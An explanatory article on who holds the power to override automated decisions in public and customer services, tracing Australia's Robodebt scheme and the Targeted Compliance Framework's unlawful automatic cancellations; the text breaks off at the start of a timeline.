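# Who can override automated decisions in public and customer services

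## What it means to override an automated decision

Overriding an automated decision means replacing or cancelling the outcome a software system has produced in someone's case. Suppose a benefits agency demands €1,140 from a woman because its computer has matched her claim with tax data showing wages for three months in spring. She phones the agency and, during the call, uploads a letter from her former employer saying that her job ended in February and that the wages belong to someone with a similar name. The call handler compares the dates and tax numbers and agrees that she owes nothing. However, he can't cancel the debt, because his system only lets him add notes or set up a repayment plan. He writes a note and advises her to object in writing, but nine days later she receives a reminder with a late fee.

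The call handler is one of the frontline staff, the caseworkers, call handlers and counter staff whom a member of the public can reach. He can see the error but lacks override authority, which is the power to override a decision in practice. That power requires a legal or delegated right, a working function in the software, and the information and time to use it. Override authority differs from discretion, which is the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes in light of a person's circumstances. The call handler doesn't need discretion here because the facts of this call allow only one lawful outcome. An agency can keep its staff's discretion very narrow and still let them correct plain mistakes.

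### Five powers that people confuse

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, treats overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as separate interventions. Decisions about debts, benefits and bills need a somewhat finer division into five powers. In the table, the system owner is the person or unit with authority to change or stop the whole automated process. Job titles and limits vary between organisations, but the pattern is common in large ones.

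| Power | Effect on the caller's debt | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate the case | A note records that the debt looks wrong; the debt and the reminders continue | Nearly all frontline staff |
| Place a hold | Collection stops for a time; the debt stays on the record | Supervisors or the collections team; in some services frontline staff, for short periods |
| Correct the case | The debt disappears and the agency refunds what she has paid | Objections, appeals or specialist staff |
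| Correct all cases like it | The agency finds and repairs every debt with the same fault | The system owner, working through developers and data staff |
| Stop the process | The software issues no more such debts until someone has repaired it | The system owner, often a senior manager or minister |

Adding a note to a wrong decision does not correct it, but in some systems that is all anyone can do. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) examines two Dutch systems, one for child benefit and one for taxable income. When an official retracted a decision that the software had stored as a code, nobody could delete the code; the only technical remedy was to add a note that it was inaccurate. Other agencies base means-tested payments on the tax authority's income figure, so a wrong figure can keep causing wrong decisions elsewhere even with a note beside it.

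A hold suspends the effects of a decision, such as debt collection or disconnection, while the organisation checks whether the decision was right. It protects the person during the check without settling the dispute. Because staff can lift a hold later, letting them place one is less risky for the organisation than letting them cancel a debt.

Correcting all similar cases, rather than just one, usually involves another department. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight means recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system, and it often draws on data from many cases over days or weeks. The caller's debt came from a loose name match. If a specialist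 cancels the debt but nobody tells the system owner, the same matching rule will produce another one. Escalation means passing a case or a suspected error to someone with more authority, and the handover is the transfer of the case, the evidence and the responsibility for the next step. The call handler in the example did not escalate the case, since he left the next step to the caller.

Experts who advise on an automated process may have no power to stop it. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Students forced the algorithm's withdrawal by challenging it publicly.

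An AI agent (a language-model system that talks to people and uses software tools to act on records or accounts) may take the call handler's place. Its powers depend on the tools and permissions the organisation gives it. An agent that can write only to the notes field can annotate a decision but not change it, however well it understands the case.

### The conditions for a usable override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including by disregarding or overriding an output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the article requires this capability, not just the presence of a human, and that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can. A reviewer's place on an organisation chart is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer can override a decision. Anyone judging a service has to look for the conditions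 that would let the reviewer act.

Sterz and colleagues proposed four such conditions in 2024, and the EDPS adopts them: the system offers a means of intervening, the operator has the relevant information, the operator has the agency to override, and the operator's intentions fit the role. The EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as its example of the last condition failing, because performance targets rewarded the volume of debt notices. In a caseworker's working day, the conditions look like this.

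- A right. The law, or a delegation from someone entitled to give it, allows this person to change this outcome. The EDPS checklist asks that the written task description state the possibility of overriding explicitly.
- A function. The software contains a command that changes the outcome, and staff can find it easily.
- Information and time. Staff can see the records on which the outcome rests and have long enough to compare them with what the person says. The checklist suggests a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review.
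- No penalty. Staff can use the override, and report a fault that seems to affect the whole system, without reprisal.

The reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, because an explanation of the output can mislead them too. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written vignettes. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In the invented case, the employer's letter and the tax number give the reviewer evidence that an explanation of the matching rule could not have provided.

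Poland's job centres met some of the conditions but neglected others. Between 2014 and 2019, a profiling algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Clerks had the right to reject its result, and the software let them do so. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a report on the government's plan to scrap the tool, show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

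The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. A rate below 1% could mean that the tool is almost always right or that the reviewers are powerless, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which. In Poland, the clerks' reasons make it hard to believe that the tool was almost always right.

### How discretion moved from clerks to system designers

Clerks once had a much more direct role in decisions. In the classic account of their position, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their individual decisions add up to the agency's actual policy. Detailed rules did not prevent this. Welfare regulations,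 for example, were so long and changed so often that clerks could only apply them selectively.

Lipsky expected discretion to last, for reasons that still matter when services are automated. Many situations are too complicated for a programmed format, and many require a response to the person as well as to the facts. Discretion also supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them, which gives the welfare state some of its legitimacy.

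Even where rules were binding, staff in effect overrode them by choosing how to describe a case. Hospitals for American military veterans could not treat outpatients, except those who needed tests before a planned admission. Doctors apparently used this exception for patients they had no plan to admit. When the hospitals introduced an outpatient programme, the number of patients under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved straight from the exception to the new programme.

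Lipsky wrote that society was not ready to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats". But this change was already under way in the Dutch student grants office, and *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced it in three stages. At first the office was a street-level bureaucracy in which officials knew many of the students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and judged need for themselves. Officials also used that freedom to give women smaller grants on the ground that they could sew their own clothes, and such abuse is one reason for limiting it.

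Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Officials still assessed applications in the legal sense, but in practice they only pressed a button. Bovens and Zouridis call this second form a screen-level bureaucracy. A new act completed the change in 1986. After that, clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a student could reach a human assessor only by lodging a formal objection. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the office began to turn into a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build and maintain systems and nobody handles ordinary cases. The only staff who still deal with the public are those at help desks, who give information,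 and legal staff, who handle complaints and objections.

Discretion over Dutch traffic fines disappeared more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and, if necessary, a judge could each take the circumstances of a speeding offence into account. Afterwards cameras recorded the offence and a central agency sent out a fixed fine with no human involvement. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might have persuaded the prosecutor to reduce the fine. The new scheme removed both the legal right to reduce it and the function for doing so. At first the penalty notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

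After these changes, discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT specialists, who had to decide what the statute's vague terms meant in order to turn it into algorithms. In the student finance system, they interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone the rule covers before any of them can object, while a clerk's harms only the people whose files he handles.

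This account fits "decision factories", its term for large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. It does not extend to teaching or nursing. Later evidence supports it within those limits. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and about 90% of decisions on the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. In both systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the surrounding administrative process. Ministers and senior managers kept their formal authority, since one of them still had to approve any change the engineers proposed. The people entitled to order a correction may therefore depend on others to tell them what the software does.

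Frontline staff also keep some discretion in a less visible form. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Polish counsellors, who rarely overrode the profile, influenced it through the answers they entered. How a counsellor phrased a question, or interpreted a reply that did not fit the available answers, could change a person's category. No legal rules governed these judgements, and the unemployed person had no administrative route of appeal. Influencing the inputs is a poor substitute for an open override, because nobody else can see when staff have done it or why.

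### Contestability, and what an explanation cannot do

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Much of the research on it concerns what the person needs to know. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines a decision as contestable when the person receives enough information to form a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke it. The paper separates this from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which concerns how to get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have brought an interview has gained recourse, but that advice is based on the assumption that the rejection was correct.

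That sentence about the internship is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how different inputs would have changed the output. Huang and Grote consider such explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data. The agency could truthfully tell the woman in the example that she would have no debt if her spring wages had been lower. This would help her only if it led her to ask which wages the agency had on record.

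In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) define two standards for a correct decision. For a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay, the normatively correct decision is to approve applicants who would in fact repay and reject those who would not. The bank cannot observe this when it decides. At best, it can approve a loan if the probability of repayment, given the applicant's features, such as income and age, exceeds a threshold that reflects how much risk the bank accepts. This is the epistemically correct decision. The actual decision uses a model's estimate of that probability, and recorded features that may differ from the applicant's true ones. An applicant has grounds to contest the actual decision if it departs from either standard.

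Common explanation methods, they argue, establish less than this. Combined with a sound intuition, for instance that asking for a larger loan should not raise the chance of approval, an explanation can reveal that the model errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of the applicant's data. It does not show that the model erred about her. Three kinds of evidence do give grounds for reversal by the decision maker's own standards:

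- incorrect feature values, where correcting the record would change the result;
- neglected overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's inputs that would overturn the result;
- predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree about the person.

The employer's letter in the invented case is evidence of an incorrect feature value, and the call handler accepted it, so neither side lacked information. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation between the individual and the decision maker, seldom in court, and argue that a decision maker who holds to its own principles should concede. This assumes that the person who answers the call can act for the decision maker. Where frontline staff can only add notes to a case, the woman could still owe €1,140 even after receiving a perfect explanation and the agency's agreement that it was wrong.

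Institutions also have reasons to keep it that way. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 cases in which individuals, campaign groups, employees or regulators made demands of those responsible for an AI system. The responses included denying responsibility, restricting how people could contest the system, defending the algorithm and delaying. Success was often partial or reversible. The cases were chosen because they were well documented and high impact, so the pattern may not hold for everyday complaints about a bill. Even so, the paper's advice to people who contest a system closely fits the woman's position. It recommends treating implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure after the institution has conceded the point.

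## Tracing who can change a decision, with Robodebt as the case

To find out who can override decisions in a service, take one decision that is plainly wrong and follow it from the notice to its correction. At each step where someone handles the case, ask four questions:

1. Who can see the error? That person needs the records that prove it, and permission to rely on them.
2. Who can hold the decision? A hold counts only if the reminders, deductions and collection calls really stop.
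3. Who can correct it? The debt has to fall to the right amount, and the organisation has to return any money it has taken.
4. Who can stop the process? Somebody must have the authority to switch it off, and word of the fault must reach them.

An investigator can answer these questions by watching staff try each action on a test case and then checking whether the next reminder still goes out. In the invented case of the €1,140 debt, the trace would end at the woman's written objection, because the call handler did not escalate anything.

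Tracing who can change a decision should cover both the individual case and the fault behind it, because the fault can remain after any one debt is corrected. Inquiries into Australia's Robodebt scheme had the power to compel documents, and they recorded both in unusual detail, from the first letters up to the Cabinet.

### How averaging created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the Centrelink benefits service, used it to demand repayments from people who were receiving benefits or had received them years earlier. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report of May 2022, estimates that about 433,000 people faced illegitimate debts totalling A$1.73 billion. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints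 the Commission's overview of how the scheme worked.

The tax office gave DHS the yearly pay that each person's employers had reported. DHS's software compared this with the earnings the person had declared each fortnight. Where the two differed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, and treated each share as that fortnight's income. It did the same to people who logged on and confirmed that the total was right, though nobody had warned them that it would.

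Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. The year's pay is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. Suppose also that a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. These rates are only illustrative. The false debt is then:

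- 0.50 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425 for each fortnight on benefit
- A$425 × 13 = A$5,525 for the year

DHS routinely added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to A$6,077.50. The correct debt is zero because the person had no income in any fortnight they claimed for.

If the employer had reported dates showing that the job lasted exactly 13 fortnights, the software would have assigned the whole A$26,000 to those fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Averaging can also miss a real debt. At the same rates, someone who stayed on benefit all year and failed to declare A$300 in every second fortnight would owe A$975, but the software would average the income to A$150 a fortnight and find no debt.

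DHS had evidence of this unreliability before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), DHS's 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. The Social Security Act 1991 tied entitlement to a person's actual income in each fortnight. Officials had seldom used averaging before, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings had been steady.

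### What the compliance officer could no longer do

Comparing tax data with declared income was an old practice. Robodebt changed the work that DHS's compliance officers had done between finding a discrepancy and raising a debt.

| Stage | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting cases | About 20,000 files a year, with the largest discrepancies and the likeliest overpayments | 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years |
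| First check | An officer read the file and contacted the person | A letter sent the person to a website |
| Employer records | The officer could require them from the employer | The person had to find payslips up to about five years old |
| Unexplained discrepancy | The officer gathered more evidence before deciding whether a debt existed | The software averaged the yearly figure and raised a debt |

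For each year of tax data, the plan covered about 14 times as many cases as before. Under the older procedure, an officer could see the file, get better evidence, and close the case before any debt existed if the discrepancy had an innocent explanation. One person therefore had most of what override authority requires. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to people who had received benefits, for whom evidence was much harder to get. DHS told them on its own website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefit.

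Many people never learned that they had anything to disprove. DHS wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses or through online accounts they had stopped checking, and in the 2015 pilots about 60% of people did not respond. By 27 January 2017, after four months of full operation, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so even people who read them carefully could not find the mistake.

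Robodebt was designed to keep people away from staff, because the projected savings depended on it. The overview in the Tasmanian Times records that DHS employees, drawing on "behavioural insights", deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Managers told compliance officers to direct people online.

People who did get through often reached someone who could not help. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes an account that a Centrelink employee gave a journalist in January 2017. The whistleblower described recurring errors, such as software that counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. The whistleblower also alleged that officers were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. If so, an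 officer could have the proof on file and still lack permission to use it. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, dictated a response to the journalist in under 15 minutes without addressing the incorrect debts, and a media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect. Yet DHS was introducing a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

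The most direct evidence about overrides comes from an advocate who spoke to the Senate committee, in a chapter that the blog post *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces. Her client, a woman with an acquired brain injury, had asked the tribunal to review her debt. Recovery was supposed to pause during the review, and the agency confirmed that the pause was on her record. The debt recovery team kept calling her anyway. Staff first suggested that the calls were a scam, then admitted that the agency's computer was making them and that the calls "can't be overridden". They could only offer to reduce the amount she had to repay.

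The committee cited this as a sign of how far automation had gone. It is one second-hand account, and it concerns the collection calls rather than the calculation of the debt. In this account, someone with the authority to place a hold had recorded one, but the system that made the calls did not act on it. Staff had more freedom to negotiate the repayment than to leave her alone until the tribunal had decided.

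DHS began deducting money automatically from current recipients' benefits if they had not agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days of the debt notice. For former recipients, it could order the tax office or a bank to hand over money, and its systems generated the vast majority of those orders without human involvement. It also paid outside debt collectors on commission. Commissioner Catherine Holmes recommended in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) that staff neither begin nor continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly authorises it. The brain-injured woman already had such a pause on paper, so an agency that adopts the recommendation still has to check that every collection system applies the pause.

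### How far the warnings travelled

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw the fault before DHS launched the online system. In the first months of 2016, staff were already raising averaged debts by hand. Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She described this as being asked to commit a fraudulent act. She then took her concerns to an assistant director and a director.

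In January 2017 the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income and calculated debts. Taylor replied the next month that Campbell was being misled. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns Taylor and the whistleblower had raised.

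Taylor's warning reached the top of the department but had no effect on the scheme. Her case is a useful test of the Royal Commission's recommendations on frontline staff, which call for genuine consultation when the agency designs a programme and a process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback. Taylor did get a meeting and an assurance in response, but no one was obliged to investigate whether the debts were wrong and to put the debts on hold until they knew.

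The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had more power over individual debts. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, set aside a Robodebt, ruling that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which the department had the legal power to obtain. A DHS lawyer concluded there were no grounds for appeal. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the findings, DHS then carried out such rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging for everyone else, pointing out that not every tribunal member had adopted the same reasoning.

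Very few outsiders could challenge that position, because first-tier rulings were not public. DHS did not tell other tribunal members about the adverse decisions or that it had chosen not to appeal them. Each new applicant therefore had to make the argument again, starting from notices that barely explained the debt. The rulings also did not reach the people who could have stopped the scheme. Under an agreement between the departments, DHS was supposed to refer significant rulings to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation, but it did not do so until mid-2018. Holmes recommended creating a system to bring such rulings to senior officials in both departments, and publishing those with wider consequences.

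The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and makes recommendations, looked at the scheme as a whole in early 2017. DSS held legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials at first withheld this advice, then supplied it with more favourable advice from 2017 and a false claim that DHS had changed the proposal to meet the earlier concerns. In the April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the technical problems but accepted that the business rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound. The Ombudsman's office returned to the question of legality in a 2019 draft report, but Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, persuaded it to remove the discussion of it.

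By then DSS had another reason to stop. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent it a draft opinion that averaging employer-reported income was not a permissible way to determine entitlement. DSS paid the invoice, never asked for a final version, and did nothing with the draft.

DHS had less control over the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton applied for judicial review of her debt in February 2019. The next month, government lawyers advised DHS that averaging could not establish the debt. The department could defend the method in court or recalculate the debt using other evidence. It chose to recalculate, hoping to reach zero and end the case. Masterton would have welcomed that correction at the outset, but DHS was now using it to prevent a ruling that would help other people with averaged debts.

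Deanna Amato brought a similar case in June 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income. The opinion reached DHS on 24 September. The minister responsible, Stuart Robert, received it five weeks later, although the Royal Commission found that he had known of government lawyers' earlier advice since July. On 8 November he told Leon to stop using averaged data to raise debts, and announced the change on 19 November. The government then settled Amato's case with a court declaration that the averaged data could not establish her debt.

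The announcement came 32 months after Carney's ruling, but the minister gave the order ten days after receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion.

The software did not prevent DHS from changing the scheme. From February to August 2017, during the first wave of bad publicity, DHS suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not started or finished their review. But the scheme lacked a clear system owner. DHS ran it, DSS was responsible for the law, and the Cabinet had approved the savings. Tudge changed parts of the process in 2017 but believed that the Cabinet's decision bound him to its basic features. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed this, but found that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

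### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and in May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose the unjust enrichment claim. The government soon agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, adding A$112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission exposed what officials knew, the class action's lawyers challenged that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

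Refunds came too late for some people, including two young men who had died by suicide after DHS pursued them. The Royal Commission heard from their mothers and was confident that these were not the only such deaths. The scheme also failed as a savings measure. The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings but achieved an estimated A$406 million, while running and then dismantling the scheme cost A$971 million.

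Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reported that the NACC declined to investigate them in 2024, saying the Royal Commission had fully explored the issues. The NACC reversed that decision, opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was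 social services minister in 2015. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

These findings are narrower than the Royal Commission's. Holmes had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed the Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry. The anti-corruption body had to decide whether conduct met the statutory definition of corruption, and poor judgement or silence can fall short of that. SBS reported that a separate public service inquiry found Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times, and that ten other officials had also breached it.

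Both findings of corruption concern information intended for someone who could have stopped the scheme. The Cabinet committee could have refused the proposal, and an Ombudsman's report that declared averaging unlawful would have been very hard for ministers to ignore. A trace therefore needs to identify who can halt a process, who prepares that person's briefings, and whether bad news can reach that person another way.

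### Was the unlawful rule the main cause?

Robodebt arguably failed because its central rule was unlawful, in which case making it easier for call handlers to override decisions would not have fixed the underlying problem. There is good evidence for this view. DHS employees were raising averaged debts by hand from July 2015, a year before the online system went live, so having a person in the process did not prevent the error. In 2017 DHS added a manual step before the calculation, but averaging still featured in between 52% and 66% of debts over the scheme's last three financial years. Adding more officers would not have made the debts lawful if they followed the same unlawful instruction.

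An override also helps only if somebody asks for one, so giving call handlers more authority would not have helped the majority who did not respond in the pilots. Holmes took a similar view of appeals, describing Robodebt as a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

However, the rule and the missing powers are harder to separate than this suggests. Averaging could be lawful where other evidence showed that the result matched the person's real income, for example where the recipient confirmed a regular wage. Finding that evidence had been the compliance officer's job. When DHS removed the employer checks and told officers to rely on the yearly figure, it turned an occasional estimate into an unlawful basis for debt. Taylor described the same change in her complaint. As an officer, she could see evidence that no debt existed, but she was instructed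 to ignore it. Holmes also called the removal of the human element at the outset a key factor in the harm.

Access to staff may have made some difference, judging by the department's figures. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 eventually led to a debt. Under the version that replaced the first online system in 2017, about 48% of people who received a letter had no debt raised against them. By then DHS had brought in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The comparison is loose because DHS had also changed other parts of the process, and the later figure may include unfinished reviews.

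The unlawful rule better explains why so many debts were wrong. It does not explain why DHS pursued people after its own officers had seen the proof, or why the scheme lasted 32 months after a ruling that the department chose not to appeal. Those failures happened because officers could not act on evidence, holds did not stop the calls, and warnings did not oblige anyone to halt the process. Stronger powers for frontline staff would have spared many of the people who reached them. Only a rule against raising a debt without evidence of earnings, or someone at the top willing to stop the scheme when the tribunal found that evidence missing, could have protected people who never replied to a letter.

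## Checking that the software offers the choice the law gives

Robodebt applied an unlawful rule from its first day. Software that follows the law can also become unlawful if Parliament changes the law and the agency doesn't update the system. This happened in Australia in April 2022, in the system that penalises unemployed people for missing appointments and other required tasks. An amendment gave officials a choice about whether to cancel someone's benefit, but the software kept cancelling benefits automatically. By the time the department stopped the automatic cancellations in July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully.

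Anyone can look for this kind of fault by comparing the choices staff have in law with the options on their screens.

### One word in the Act, nothing new on the screen

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets its policy and runs its main computer system. Services Australia, formerly DHS, pays the benefits and decides on the penalties. Contracted employment services firms, known as providers, set most people's tasks and record a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can cope with the tasks, the person enters the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second two weeks'. At the third, the payment stops, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

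Before 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 said that the Secretary, DEWR's head, "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. On that date, "must" changed to "may". The table shows what happens after a third failure under each version, based on the account in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

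| Step | Law before the amendment | Law after the amendment | What happened under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Excuse | An officer decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse | The same | The officer spoke to the person and decided |
| 2. Penalty (the missing choice) | Nothing to decide | The officer decides whether cancellation is appropriate in the person's circumstances | Nobody made this decision, and the screen had no place for it |
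| 3. Record | The officer records the failure | The officer records the failure and the decision about the penalty | The officer recorded the failure |
| 4. Effect | The payment ends | The payment ends only if the officer has chosen that | The software cancelled the payment at once |

The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Under the new wording, an officer could find that this person had no excuse and still decide not to cancel the payment. The screen combined those two judgements into one, so an officer who thought cancellation too harsh could have prevented it only by accepting an excuse she did not believe or by not recording the failure.

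Adding a button would not have solved the whole problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officers did not consider the second question at all, and the agencies had not updated their procedures or software to reflect the new legal power staff had.

Officers did use the choice they had. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged Penalty Zone failures between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person. Common reasons included illness and confusion about the requirement. That is far above the rate of under 1% among Polish job-centre clerks, so it is hard to argue that officers would have ignored a second choice if they had known about it and the system had offered it.

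DEWR later reviewed all 964 people's cases, intending to compensate those who would have kept their payments if someone had exercised the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, about two-thirds. The real proportion could be lower, because an agency making amends may be more generous than an officer would have been at the time. Even so, the reviews suggest that exercising the discretion properly would have changed the result for a large share of these people.

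### How two agencies missed the change

Part of DEWR's aim was to support an existing practice, in which staff quickly restored a cancelled payment if the person soon gave a good excuse. DEWR did not set out to give officers a broad new power, and it told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it planned no changes to its processes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. The explanatory memorandum supports that account of the intention. But it also describes a power to withhold a penalty whenever it was "not the appropriate response", and the words Parliament passed were just as broad.

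DEWR's policy team believed that the lawyers drafting the amendment understood how the automation worked, the lawyers believed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do, and neither team checked with the other. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions.

In April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support current processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia had identified no impact. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the bill went to Parliament a month later. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached the view that there was no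 impact.

After the law changed, each agency missed the fault in its quality checks for a different reason. DEWR tested new software releases against its business rules, the written instructions programmers work from. Those rules had not changed, so software that followed them would pass. Services Australia checked whether the legislation supported decisions, but it assumed automatic cancellation was lawful.

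The Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) recommends basing a system's tests on the legislation, repeating them each time the system is modified, and monitoring the system's decisions throughout its life. The repeat tests would not have caught this fault, because the amendment changed the law but not the system. An agency therefore also needs to run the tests whenever the law changes.

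The guide also advises agencies not to automate a discretion until they have independent external legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether every discretion needs a human decision-maker. Australian social security law lets computer programs make decisions on the Secretary's behalf. DEWR could not have relied on this to defend its software, because the software had no step that weighed the person's circumstances and so did not exercise the new discretion.

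The consulting firm Deloitte, which DEWR hired to review the system, looked for signs that it had ever offered staff a choice. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports no evidence that such a function had been built in or later disabled. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes more than 370 business rules without a consistent link to the law or policy behind them. Rules about people's obligations were mixed with rules that only kept the software running. To find out how the system had handled a particular person, staff had to work backwards from the code and records. When "must" became "may" in the law, they had no reliable way to look up which rules depended on "must".

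Deloitte's work needs some caution. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) says the review covered neither Services Australia's systems nor human decision-making. The first version of the Final Report also contained faulty citations and errors in its summary of Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR and admitted it had not followed appropriate review processes. The finding about the missing choice is still sound, because the Ombudsman reached it separately, from the agencies' own answers.

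### From the first warning to the pause

The timeline in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, with the date of the first letters from the second report, runs as follows:

- 8 April 2022: the amendment takes effect.
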